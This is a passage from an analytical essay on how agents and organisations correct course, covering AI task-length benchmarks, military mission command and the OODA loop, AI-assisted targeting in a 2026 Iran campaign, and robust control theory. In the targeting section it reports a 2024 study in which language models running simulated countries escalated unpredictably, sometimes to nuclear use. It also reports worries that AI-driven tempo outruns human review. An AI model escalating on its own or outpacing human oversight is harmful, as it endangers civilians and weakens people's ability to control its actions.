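Larger models coped better with long records but not with faulty ones. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters did worse as the number of errors in the record rose. Asking the models to check their answers helped only partly. Deleting the earlier turns worked better, and so did using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 models with this kind of reasoning were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, or because their training rewarded correct results instead of likely text.

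In engineering terms, self-conditioning is positive feedback, because an error makes further errors more likely. To correct its course, a model therefore needs not only access to its own history but also some sign of which parts were mistakes and a tendency to move away from them. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website.

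Sinha and colleagues also asked leading models of 2025 to add up as many numbers as possible in one turn while being right at least 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If its mistakes were independent, GPT-5 made about one in every 10,000 steps. Models that answered without writing out their reasoning could not get beyond six steps. An agent as accurate as GPT-5 can get through a long stretch of routine work with less outside feedback. However, the exercise has only one correct plan and no surprises, and the researchers warn that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

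### How long a task an agent can finish

Real tasks often have surprises, and a programmer's tools report many of them immediately. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how difficult a task agents can complete in such settings. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the number of hours a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

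These horizons have grown fast. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had so few tasks of that length that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

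The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's estimates of human working time were all too high or all too low by as much as individuals' times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also finds that going from tasks that take people three minutes to tasks that take 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

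An agent could have a long time horizon because it steers well or because it knows more. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new problem, which sounds like steering. But METR also attributes agents' speed partly to their taking fewer actions than people. Agents look up less and often write code in one go that a person would write and correct in stages, so on such tasks knowledge has replaced some of the steering.

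METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest that random slips explain only some failures. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks. The consistent failures probably come from gaps in the model's knowledge or abilities. More checking would not have helped with these unless the checks also filled those gaps.

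### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal*, a test of research skill, comes closer to measuring steering separately from other abilities. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave each model a research problem in AI and let it choose an experiment, see the result and choose again. A second AI system, the same for every model, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so a model could not do better just by writing better code. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

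Twenty-four human experts attempted eight problems, with at least two experts on each. The best expert attempt on each problem was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, meaning it could reach the same result with less than half the computing. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably ahead of the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

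The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months. The two rates are compatible if later gains on a problem take far more computing than early ones, because a small improvement in score then corresponds to a large saving in computing. Much of the recent progress therefore consists of reaching a given result with fewer experiments or with experiments that use less computing. This progress may not extend equally to results that no expert could reach.

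Performance on *TasteVal* still depends partly on prior knowledge, because a researcher who already knows which methods tend to work can choose good experiments without learning much from earlier ones. A direct test of steering would compare the same model's results when it must name all its experiments at the start and when it can choose each one after seeing the result of the last. The simulated robot tasks come closer to such a test, since Black and colleagues varied how often the robot took up a new plan while keeping its skill the same.

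### Work without quick answers

In *TasteVal* and most of METR's tasks, the agent can run something and see the result. Models do much worse without this feedback. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

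Other tests of judgement give similar results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could identify which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. Over 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher and 50 per cent for guessing. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' ideas with the published work of a leading scholar. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

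Slow or unclear feedback can hinder an agent both in training and in use. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward, has greatly improved models' coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with a new research direction. A model with little such practice is like the driving program that had no examples of how to get back onto the road. When it does the work, it also has no failed tests or error messages to help it correct its mistakes.

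Tests with quick feedback are therefore a poor guide to how long a job an agent can handle elsewhere. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated horizons at an 80 per cent success rate with figures from inside AI companies. The estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon that OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the estimates, which are extrapolated from other test scores and not measured directly by METR. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, none met the standard that Epoch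 expects of its employees.

These results fit Barak and Edelman's view that AI would be more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive. But the limits of forecasting don't explain all of the results, because judging a philosophical argument requires no forecast. People also have no quick way to check such judgements, yet they still do better than the models. At least part of the models' weakness must therefore come from what they have learned so far, and better training could reduce it.

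## Mission command, decision tempo and the OODA loop

Unlike the tasks in those tests, war involves an opponent who watches the other side and tries to make it fail. Armies have long argued about how much to plan in advance and who should change the plan when it goes wrong. One answer is mission command, in which a commander states the aim and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to achieve the aim as events unfold.

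### Orders that leave out the method

Mission command grew out of Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought planners could calculate how to mobilise and assemble an army. But he wrote that "no plan of operations extends with any degree of certainty" past the first clash with the enemy's main force, because each major battle creates a new situation. He kept his orders short and left tactical details to subordinates. The German field regulations of 1888 made this practice official.

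In a passage that Small Wars Journal reprints, Adolf von Schell, a German exchange officer in the United States in the 1930s, justified mission command on the grounds that only the commander on the spot can judge the conditions there and respond when they change. Later writers call the German practice *Auftragstaktik*, though the Australian Army Research Centre warns that they use the word loosely and often assume what it meant.

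The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) describes an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". It quotes a 1905 American regulation that told commanders to avoid detailed instructions if an order would take a long time to arrive, or if they could not fully forecast the circumstances in which subordinates would carry it out. These conditions correspond to a long feedback lag and a short prediction horizon.

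The manual's model is Ulysses Grant's orders to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and to damage the Confederacy's resources as far inland as he could reach. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. That aim was not in the passage the manual quotes from Grant's letter, but it followed from the letter's purpose, and Sherman could use it to decide what to do in situations that neither general had foreseen.

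Under the manual, commanders still closely control some operations, such as landing troops by helicopter or crossing a river under fire, because these require many units to act at exact times. The manual also calls for senior commanders to spend more of their time on future operations, preparing alternatives and follow-on plans, while their subordinates deal with the present. Mission command therefore requires looking ahead, but divides that work between levels of command.

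### Needing less information

In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld argued that an organisation that lacks the information for a task can either increase its capacity to process information or redesign itself and the task so that it needs less. He thought these were the only options, and that an organisation that did neither would perform worse. Ashby's imaginary general, who could not receive or dictate enough to answer every enemy manoeuvre, faces the same choice.

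*Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, distinguishes detailed command, which tries to increase the certainty an army has, from mission command, which tries to reduce the certainty it needs. Under detailed command, reports go up to the top and orders come back down. If each of four levels holds a message for two hours in each direction, the answer arrives 16 hours after the question, whereas a captain who is allowed to decide alone can answer at once.

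The captain decides faster but sees less of the situation. A battalion that acts without asking also needs its own guns and supplies, which may sit idle while another battalion runs short. Moltke accepted drawbacks like these. *The Art of Successful Command*, Israel Defense's review of van Creveld's book, puts Moltke's general staff in 1870 at no more than 70 officers for about a million troops, or one for every 14,000. Van Creveld concludes, according to the publisher's summary at Schweitzer Online, that progress in command has usually come less from better technology than from finding ways around the limits of existing technology.

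### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who retired as a colonel in 1975, gave armies their best-known theory of decision speed. He divided decision-making into observation, orientation (making sense of what one has observed), decision and action, a sequence now called the OODA loop. As Beakley recounts in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, Boyd began by trying to explain why American pilots in the Korean War shot down so many more aircraft than they lost. He credited part of the difference to the American F-86's ability to switch quickly from one manoeuvre to another.

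Boyd first drew the loop in the 1990s, for his last briefing, and his sketch differs from the ring of four equal stages in most textbooks. Orientation is the largest element. It consists of a person's culture, inheritance, experience and new information, and the work of taking ideas apart and recombining them. Arrows run from orientation to action and back to observation, bypassing the decision stage. A practised pilot can therefore act without deliberating, and prior beliefs affect what the pilot notices.

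In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition of his briefing slides, Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, "better yet", getting inside the adversary's loop. He wanted to change the situation in ways the adversary could not interpret, so that the adversary would overreact to some threats and underreact to others. Speed was one way to do this, along with deception, variety and disrupted communications.

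The popular claim that the shorter OODA loop always wins is an oversimplification, according to INFORMS (2010), a society for operations research. Boyd's admirers often blame careless readers for it. They have a point, but his slides repeatedly recommend a faster tempo.

### Why relative speed matters

Suppose an attacker moves its main force to a new place every *T* hours and never moves back. The defender takes τ hours to notice each move and shift its reserves to match. The reserves are in the right place for a fraction 1 − τ/*T* of the time, or never if τ is at least as long as *T*.

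| Defender's lag | Attacker moves every 48 hours | Every 24 hours | Every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 24 hours | 50% | 0 | 0 |

How often the reserves are in the right place depends only on the ratio of the defender's lag to the time between the attacker's moves. If the defender halves its lag from 12 hours to six while the attacker goes from moving every 24 hours to every 12, the reserves are still in the right place half the time. A sailor who halves their response time to gusts keeps the whole benefit, because responding faster doesn't make the gusts more frequent.

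The table also shows where the popular version fails. A defender that cuts its lag from 48 hours to 24 gains nothing against an attacker that moves every 24 hours. If the lag is already one hour, halving it adds only about two percentage points.

Speed can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the attacker moves daily, and the defender has a six-hour lag and correctly judges where to send its reserves 90 per cent of the time. Its reserves are then in the right place 68 per cent of the time. If cutting the lag to three hours lowers the accuracy of its judgement to 70 per cent, that figure falls to 61 per cent.

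*Command and Control Theory* makes a stronger claim, that the slower side falls further behind with every cycle. Whether it does depends on which situations the slower side handles first. Suppose a new situation arises every eight hours and a headquarters needs ten hours to deal with each. If it handles them in order, its first response comes ten hours after the situation arises, but its response to a situation that arises four days later comes after 34 hours. If it always starts on the latest situation and drops older ones, each response still comes after the situation has changed, but the delay stays under 18 hours.

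An opponent can also attack the feedback by jamming radios, hiding its movements or staging a feint, which lengthens the defender's lag or makes its observations false. A defender that always sends its reserves to the first reported attack has a closed-loop policy, and an attacker who knows the policy can control where those reserves go. Yu and colleagues also let an opponent choose the disturbances in their control results, but their planner always sees the next few in advance, which a real enemy tries to prevent.

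### France in 1940

Boyd's slides give the German defeat of France in 1940 as an example of his idea. The Allies had more tanks and guns than the Germans. On 10 May the Germans attacked the Netherlands and northern Belgium, and the best Allied divisions advanced to meet them. Meanwhile, seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions were moving through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, further south. They crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in the north.

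Tempo mattered. French commanders near Sedan ordered a counter-attack on the evening of 13 May but did not launch it until the next morning, when German tanks were already across the river. On 17 May General Heinz Guderian's superior ordered him to halt. Guderian offered to resign, then obtained permission for a "reconnaissance in force" and used it to keep advancing. Writers often cite the episode as an example of initiative, although it was close to disobedience.

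Historians disagree about how much doctrine explains the outcome of the campaign. Robert Doughty, in *The Breaking Point* (1990), puts much of the blame on French doctrine, under which officers had trained for a slow, centrally controlled battle. Karl-Heinz Frieser argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that Germany had no ready-made doctrine of lightning war and that the campaign was a gamble that succeeded because officers like Guderian improvised. Ernest May's *Strange Victory* (2000) gives more credit to German intelligence and war games, from which German planners correctly predicted that Allied commanders would be slow to recognise the main attack.

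May's account weakens the case for using 1940 as an example of feedback replacing foresight. The Germans didn't need to forecast each day's fighting, but they did need to predict correctly how the Allies would react. The Allies used feedback when they saw an attack in Belgium and moved to meet it, and this took them into the German trap. A faster advance into Belgium would have made their position worse.

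### Good tactics and lost wars

Germany lost both world wars despite its skill at local correction. Nelsen, an American officer, describes how the German army of the First World War trained even its sergeants to act without orders, and how this produced impressive tactical results. In March 1918 its troops broke through the British lines and advanced about 60 kilometres, but they failed to split the Allies, and Germany could not replace the men it lost.

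Germany had already made a larger mistake that sergeants could not correct by using their initiative. In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff calculated that submarines could force Britain to make peace within five months by sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month. They sank about that much on average for the first six months, but Holtzendorff had misjudged how his opponents would respond. Britain grouped its merchant ships into convoys, and the United States entered the war in April 1917.

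In 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union, expecting to win within months, and in December it declared war on the United States. The later years of the war are a poor test of mission command, because Hitler increasingly controlled operations in detail and Germany's enemies had far greater resources. But even perfect delegation could not by itself have corrected the decisions to fight both countries, because feedback corrects a decision only if it reaches someone with the authority to change it. A captain could choose another bridge when the first was blocked, but he had no say in whom Germany fought.

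The war in Ukraine has revived interest in these ideas. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2023) notes that the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and the retired Australian general Mick Ryan all attributed Ukrainian successes to NATO-style mission command. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues gave a more mixed explanation in a 2022 study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Russian deception gave the invaders a twelve-to-one advantage in troops north of Kyiv, but the secrecy also left Russian units unprepared, and the plan had no alternatives if a rapid advance failed. When the advance failed, massed Ukrainian artillery fire did much of the damage.

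The Russian plan relied on speed but was nearly open-loop, so the opening weeks are evidence that being able to change course is valuable. They are weaker evidence for mission command in particular, because massed artillery can also work under tight control.

Drones have since made it more urgent for armies to learn quickly between battles. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* describes a change from revising doctrine over years to revising it rapidly, guided by soldiers' experience trying new equipment.

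### Criticisms of the loop

Boyd published very little, and what he meant by the OODA loop changed over time. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, from a site run by admirers, acknowledges that he used the phrase from the mid-1970s without writing down what the loop was, and that as late as 1989 he still described it as a simple sequence. *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop* argues that people turned the loop into a general theory before there was enough evidence for it.

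The evidence remains thin. American pilots in Korea were better trained than many of their opponents, so we cannot tell from their record how much faster transitions helped. *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles* questions whether what holds for one pilot also holds for the commander of a large ground force. A pilot can act on a decision almost at once, but a division may need a day to carry out a decision that its general made in a minute. In *The Blind Strategist*, Stephen Robinson adds that Boyd took much of his history from self-serving German generals and the British writer Basil Liddell Hart, and accuses him of ignoring contrary evidence. Boyd's defenders reply that Robinson has too little new evidence for so serious a charge. Even if Boyd was honest, he chose his examples because they fitted his theory, so they are weak evidence for it.

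Critics also complain that the loop encourages haste. *Gotta Go Fast* (2019) observes that going faster often means "running faster off the cliff", but treats this as a distortion of Boyd's ideas. His associates used the term "incestuous amplification" for cases in which people's beliefs distort what they observe. *Speed versus Quickness* points out that an army can distort its own observations in this way, and gives drone targeting as an example. Delaying decisions can also save time overall. Allen Ward and colleagues argued in 1995 that car companies could design cars faster this way, because they would have fewer decisions to reverse.

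In *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, Greenwood and Hoffman find value in Boyd's theories but criticize his contempt for battles of attrition, which are sometimes unavoidable. An enemy with ample reserves and simple orders may win even when it is confused.

The defenders are right that the richer version of the loop avoids most of these objections, but it does so partly by predicting less. The claim that the faster side wins is testable and often false, whereas the claim that the side with the better orientation wins is hard to test unless someone can measure orientation before the battle. Historians usually infer it from the result.

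### AI and the speed of targeting

Armies are now using AI mainly for van Creveld's first option, processing more information. In the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, commanders chose targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combines radar, satellite, drone and communications data that officers previously had to find in eight or nine systems. It also suggests which unit should attack and with what weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that Maven condenses hours or days of work into minutes. NATO bought a version in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

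The White House says American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, came close to the popular version of Boyd's theory when he said that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

On the first day, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead there and at an adjacent pharmacy, the vast majority of them children. According to The New York Times (2026), American military investigators found in a preliminary report that the United States was responsible and had probably used outdated data. The school building was once part of a neighbouring military base.

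The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, explains why the error went uncorrected. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Officers reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. It is unclear whether anyone requested an optional check of the underlying intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

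Semafor's sources blame people, not AI, and Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a middle position, that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but turned it into action faster and with less opportunity to check it. This position fits the known facts best, because the targeting system could produce a strike plan in minutes, but a correction from 2019 had not reached it by 2026.

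The need to act faster than an opponent is a weak reason to skip verifying a fixed target such as a building. Taking a day to verify it does little harm unless the people inside are about to leave. Speed matters more for a missile launcher, which may move within the hour, so a slow decision can be useless.

The volume of targets is a problem even if AI is at least as accurate as people. Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 167 hours, or a full shift for 21 people. If the list grows tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the review time. Noah Sylvia, an analyst quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said the faster tempo increased pressure on commanders to produce targets quickly. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than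 humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

An earlier case shows the risk of faster observation without better orientation. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the men inside as farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was in it.

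Shabibi also studied American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier in 2017 and the number of strikes grew. AI could also help prevent errors. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic comparison with public maps could flag sites like the Minab school for human review.

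The risk of escalation comes from both sides speeding up at once. If both halve their times, as in the table, neither gains an advantage, but both have less time to discover that an alarm is false. Evidence about how AI would behave in a crisis is still limited. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and no human could overrule them in the simulation.

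## Robust control: designs that tolerate a wrong model

A planner can guard against misjudgements like Admiral Holtzendorff's by choosing a policy that works even if their model of the world is wrong. The robustness claim depends on such policies existing. Control engineers study a precise version of this problem, in which the designer is unsure how a machine responds to its controls.

A robust controller uses one fixed rule that performs acceptably for every model of the machine in a set the designer chose beforehand. An optimal controller performs best if the designer's model is right, while an adaptive controller revises its model as it observes the machine.

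### One setting for many machines

Suppose an error x grows by a factor of a at each step, and a push of u changes it by bu:

x′ = ax + bu.

If the controller applies the correction u = −kx, each step multiplies the error by a − bk. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. If k is too small, the error grows despite the correction, and if k is too large, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove.

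Now suppose the designer knows a but knows only that b lies between b_min and b_max. The chosen k must exceed (a − 1)/b_min, so that the weakest controls can hold the error. It must also be less than (a + 1)/b_max, so that the strongest don't overshoot. A single k can meet both conditions only if

b_max/b_min < (a + 1)/(a − 1).

| Growth of the error per step | Largest ratio of b_max to b_min | Largest ratio if the controller acts twice as often |
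|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 21 | 42 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The faster errors grow, the more accurate the model must be. Acting twice as often helps because the error grows only by a factor of √a between actions, so faster feedback can tolerate a somewhat less accurate model. But it doesn't help if we don't know which way the controls work, because no fixed k is safe when b might be positive or negative.

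A robust controller performs worse than one designed for the correct model. With a = 2 and b between 1 and 2.5, the best compromise is k = 1.14, which shrinks the error by at least a seventh at every step. A designer who knew that b was 1 would choose k = 2 and remove the error in one step. Under random disturbances with b = 1, the mean squared error is 3.8 times as large with k = 1.14 as with k = 2. But if b is 2.5, k = 2 makes the error triple at every step.

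An adaptive controller can avoid this drawback if b stays constant. Without disturbances, it can work out b from the effect of a single push and then set k = a/b. But adaptation works only if the controller learns faster than the machine changes. If b alternates between 1 and 2.5, a controller that uses the previous step's value is always wrong, and the error grows 3.6-fold every two steps, whereas the robust controller still shrinks it.

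### Doyle's counterexample

By the 1970s, control theorists had a standard method for designing optimal controllers, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It minimises quadratic costs, as in the planning problems described earlier, for a machine whose sensors are noisy and don't measure everything. A Kalman filter estimates what the sensors miss by running a model of the machine and correcting the model's estimates with each new measurement.

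When the sensors do measure everything, the controller needs no filter, and the optimal design has a guaranteed safety margin. In continuous time, it stays stable if the controls are half as strong as the model says, or any amount stronger, and it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. Engineers still rely on this guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), on aircraft that rock from side to side, describes it as useful because it holds at every flight condition that a production design covers.

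In 1978 John Doyle asked what margins remain guaranteed once the controller depends on a filter. The entire abstract of his paper reads "There are none", as MacMillan and McCuller (2026) note in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*. Doyle's counterexample is an unstable system with two state variables, one control and one sensor. Let q be the penalty on errors relative to control effort, and σ the strength of the disturbances. The loop becomes unstable if the controls are stronger than the model says by a factor of

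1 + 1/(fd), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

With q = σ = 1, the design tolerates controls up to about 6 per cent too strong, and this tolerance falls towards zero as q and σ rise. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a version of the example that fails if the controls are 0.07 per cent too strong or 2 per cent too weak.

The weakness arises because the filter uses the model to predict the effects of the controller's own pushes. If the real pushes are stronger than the model predicts, the filter wrongly treats the difference as a disturbance, and the controller reacts to it.

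Doyle showed that LQG controllers can be fragile, not that they all are. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) calculates how much model error any particular design can tolerate, and the amount is always greater than zero. No single figure covers all designs, so engineers have to check each one. They can also improve the margins by designing the filter for noise that differs from the real noise. In calculations in the notes *doyle counterexample*, one such change let the controls range from about half to 167 times their modelled strength. A much simpler industrial controller tolerated anything above a third of the modelled strength.

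### The small-gain condition

Doyle's result helped to motivate H-infinity control, which makes model error part of the design problem. The designer represents the real machine as the model plus an unknown component, and assumes only that this component's output is never more than ε times the size of its input. If the rest of the loop amplifies signals by at most M at any frequency, a signal that goes once round the loop returns at no more than εM times its original size. When εM is less than 1, the signal dies away, and the small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop is stable for any unknown component within the assumed limit.

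H-infinity design chooses the controller with the lowest peak M, while LQG minimises an average over all frequencies. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020) applies the condition to a machine the designer knows only from data. The designer estimates a model, bounds its error by ε, and picks a controller that stabilises every machine within that bound.

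In the example above, M is at least a, and setting k = a/b, with b at its middle value, achieves this minimum. The controller therefore tolerates a fractional error in b of up to 1/a. With a = 2, b can be anywhere between 50 and 150 per cent of its middle value, which gives the ratio of 3 in the table. For a 10 cm stick and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the stick-balancing bound is 19.5, so no controller is guaranteed to balance the stick if the hand's response may differ from the model by more than about 5 per cent.

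MacMillan and McCuller applied both methods to a model of LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves. LIGO needs feedback to keep its mirrors aligned, but the feedback adds noise that hides faint signals. The optimal LQG controllers all had phase margins below 10 degrees, while engineers usually want at least 30. Limiting the peak to about 1.27 raised the margin to about 45 degrees.

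Each increase in the margin also increased the noise, so a robust controller performs worse than the theoretical optimum. But at the same margin as LIGO's present hand-tuned controller, the new designs lost only about a tenth as much detection range to noise.

### Guarantees for learned controllers

A neural network trained to control a machine can have the same weakness as Doyle's example. In *React to Surprises* (2025), an ordinary network with memory learned to balance a pole of uncertain mass. It did well over most of the range but became unstable when the pole was light. A second network, whose structure satisfies the small-gain condition however it is trained, stayed stable for every mass and performed almost as well as the best fixed linear controller for a known mass. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) also builds stability into the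 network's structure.

Other researchers train a network and then try to prove that it is stable. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) explains that this is hard because training uses a finite number of examples, but stability has to hold at every point in between. One solution is to pair the learning program with another that searches for states where the proof fails, so that the learner can correct those failures.

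*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) reports results for a pendulum whose controls may be up to 25 per cent stronger or weaker than expected. The certified set of starting angles and speeds was more than seven times as large as the set an older method could certify. These results suggest that a learned controller need not be fragile, although a pendulum is far simpler than a robot that folds laundry.

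### A malign opponent for economists

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control for decision-makers such as central banks. Their 2004 paper with colleagues, *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describes a planner who has a reference model but suspects that it is slightly wrong. The planner chooses a policy as if a malign opponent will then pick the model under which that policy does worst.

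The opponent's penalty is θ times the relative entropy, which measures how far the chosen model's probabilities depart from those of the reference model. This penalty leads the opponent to multiply the probability of each outcome by e^(loss/θ) and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a policy a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 10 and otherwise no loss. The planner acts as if the chance were 11 per cent when θ is 100, 23 per cent when θ is 10, and 45 per cent when θ is 5. A low θ therefore means little trust in the model, and an infinite θ gives the ordinary optimal policy. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* shows that a planner who trusts the model completely but especially dislikes risk could make the same decisions.

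Planning for the worst case can make a policy more or less aggressive. A planner who fears an extra disturbance pushes harder, so that the disturbance adds to a smaller error. But if the fear is that the controls are stronger than expected, the planner may push more gently, as in the example with k = 1.14. Barlevy (2010) also argues in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* that worst-case planning doesn't always mean reacting more aggressively to news.

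Critics ask how the planner should decide which models to guard against. Hansen and Sargent answer that the planner should guard against those that would be hard to distinguish from the reference model using the available data. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent use the statistics of detection to limit the set of models in this way.

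Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend checking how much robustness is plausible by calculating how often a statistical test would pick the wrong model. Suppose shocks average zero in the reference model and 0.2 in a rival, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. After 100 independent observations, the best test would pick the wrong model about 16 per cent of the time, so the rival is worth guarding against. If the rival's average were 0.4, the test would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, and there would be less reason to guard against it.

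In 2001, Sims had objected in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* that economists were applying these methods to minor doubts and ignoring major ones. They protected policies against errors in a model's coefficients, but the model left out the fact that interest rates cannot fall far below zero. Sims warned that a central bank aiming for very low inflation might hit this limit and lose control of prices. American interest rates fell almost to zero at the end of 2008.

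The statistical test does not fully answer Sims. If the reference model gives an outcome a probability of zero, multiplying by e^(loss/θ) leaves it at zero, however small θ is. The imaginary opponent can therefore make a listed danger more likely but cannot add a new one. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification*, a later work by Hansen and Sargent, separates doubt about which of several models is right from the fear that all of them are wrong. This lets a planner include models with very different dangers, but someone still has to propose them. Sims accepts worst-case calculations as one tool for assessing uncertainty, but not as a replacement for assessing it.

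### Robust yet fragile

The same limitation applies to machines. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define robustness only for a particular property of a system and a particular set of disturbances. They give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed on its first flight. Its backup computer ran the same faulty software as the main one, so both failed. The fault was in code left over from Ariane 4 that wasn't needed during that phase of the flight.

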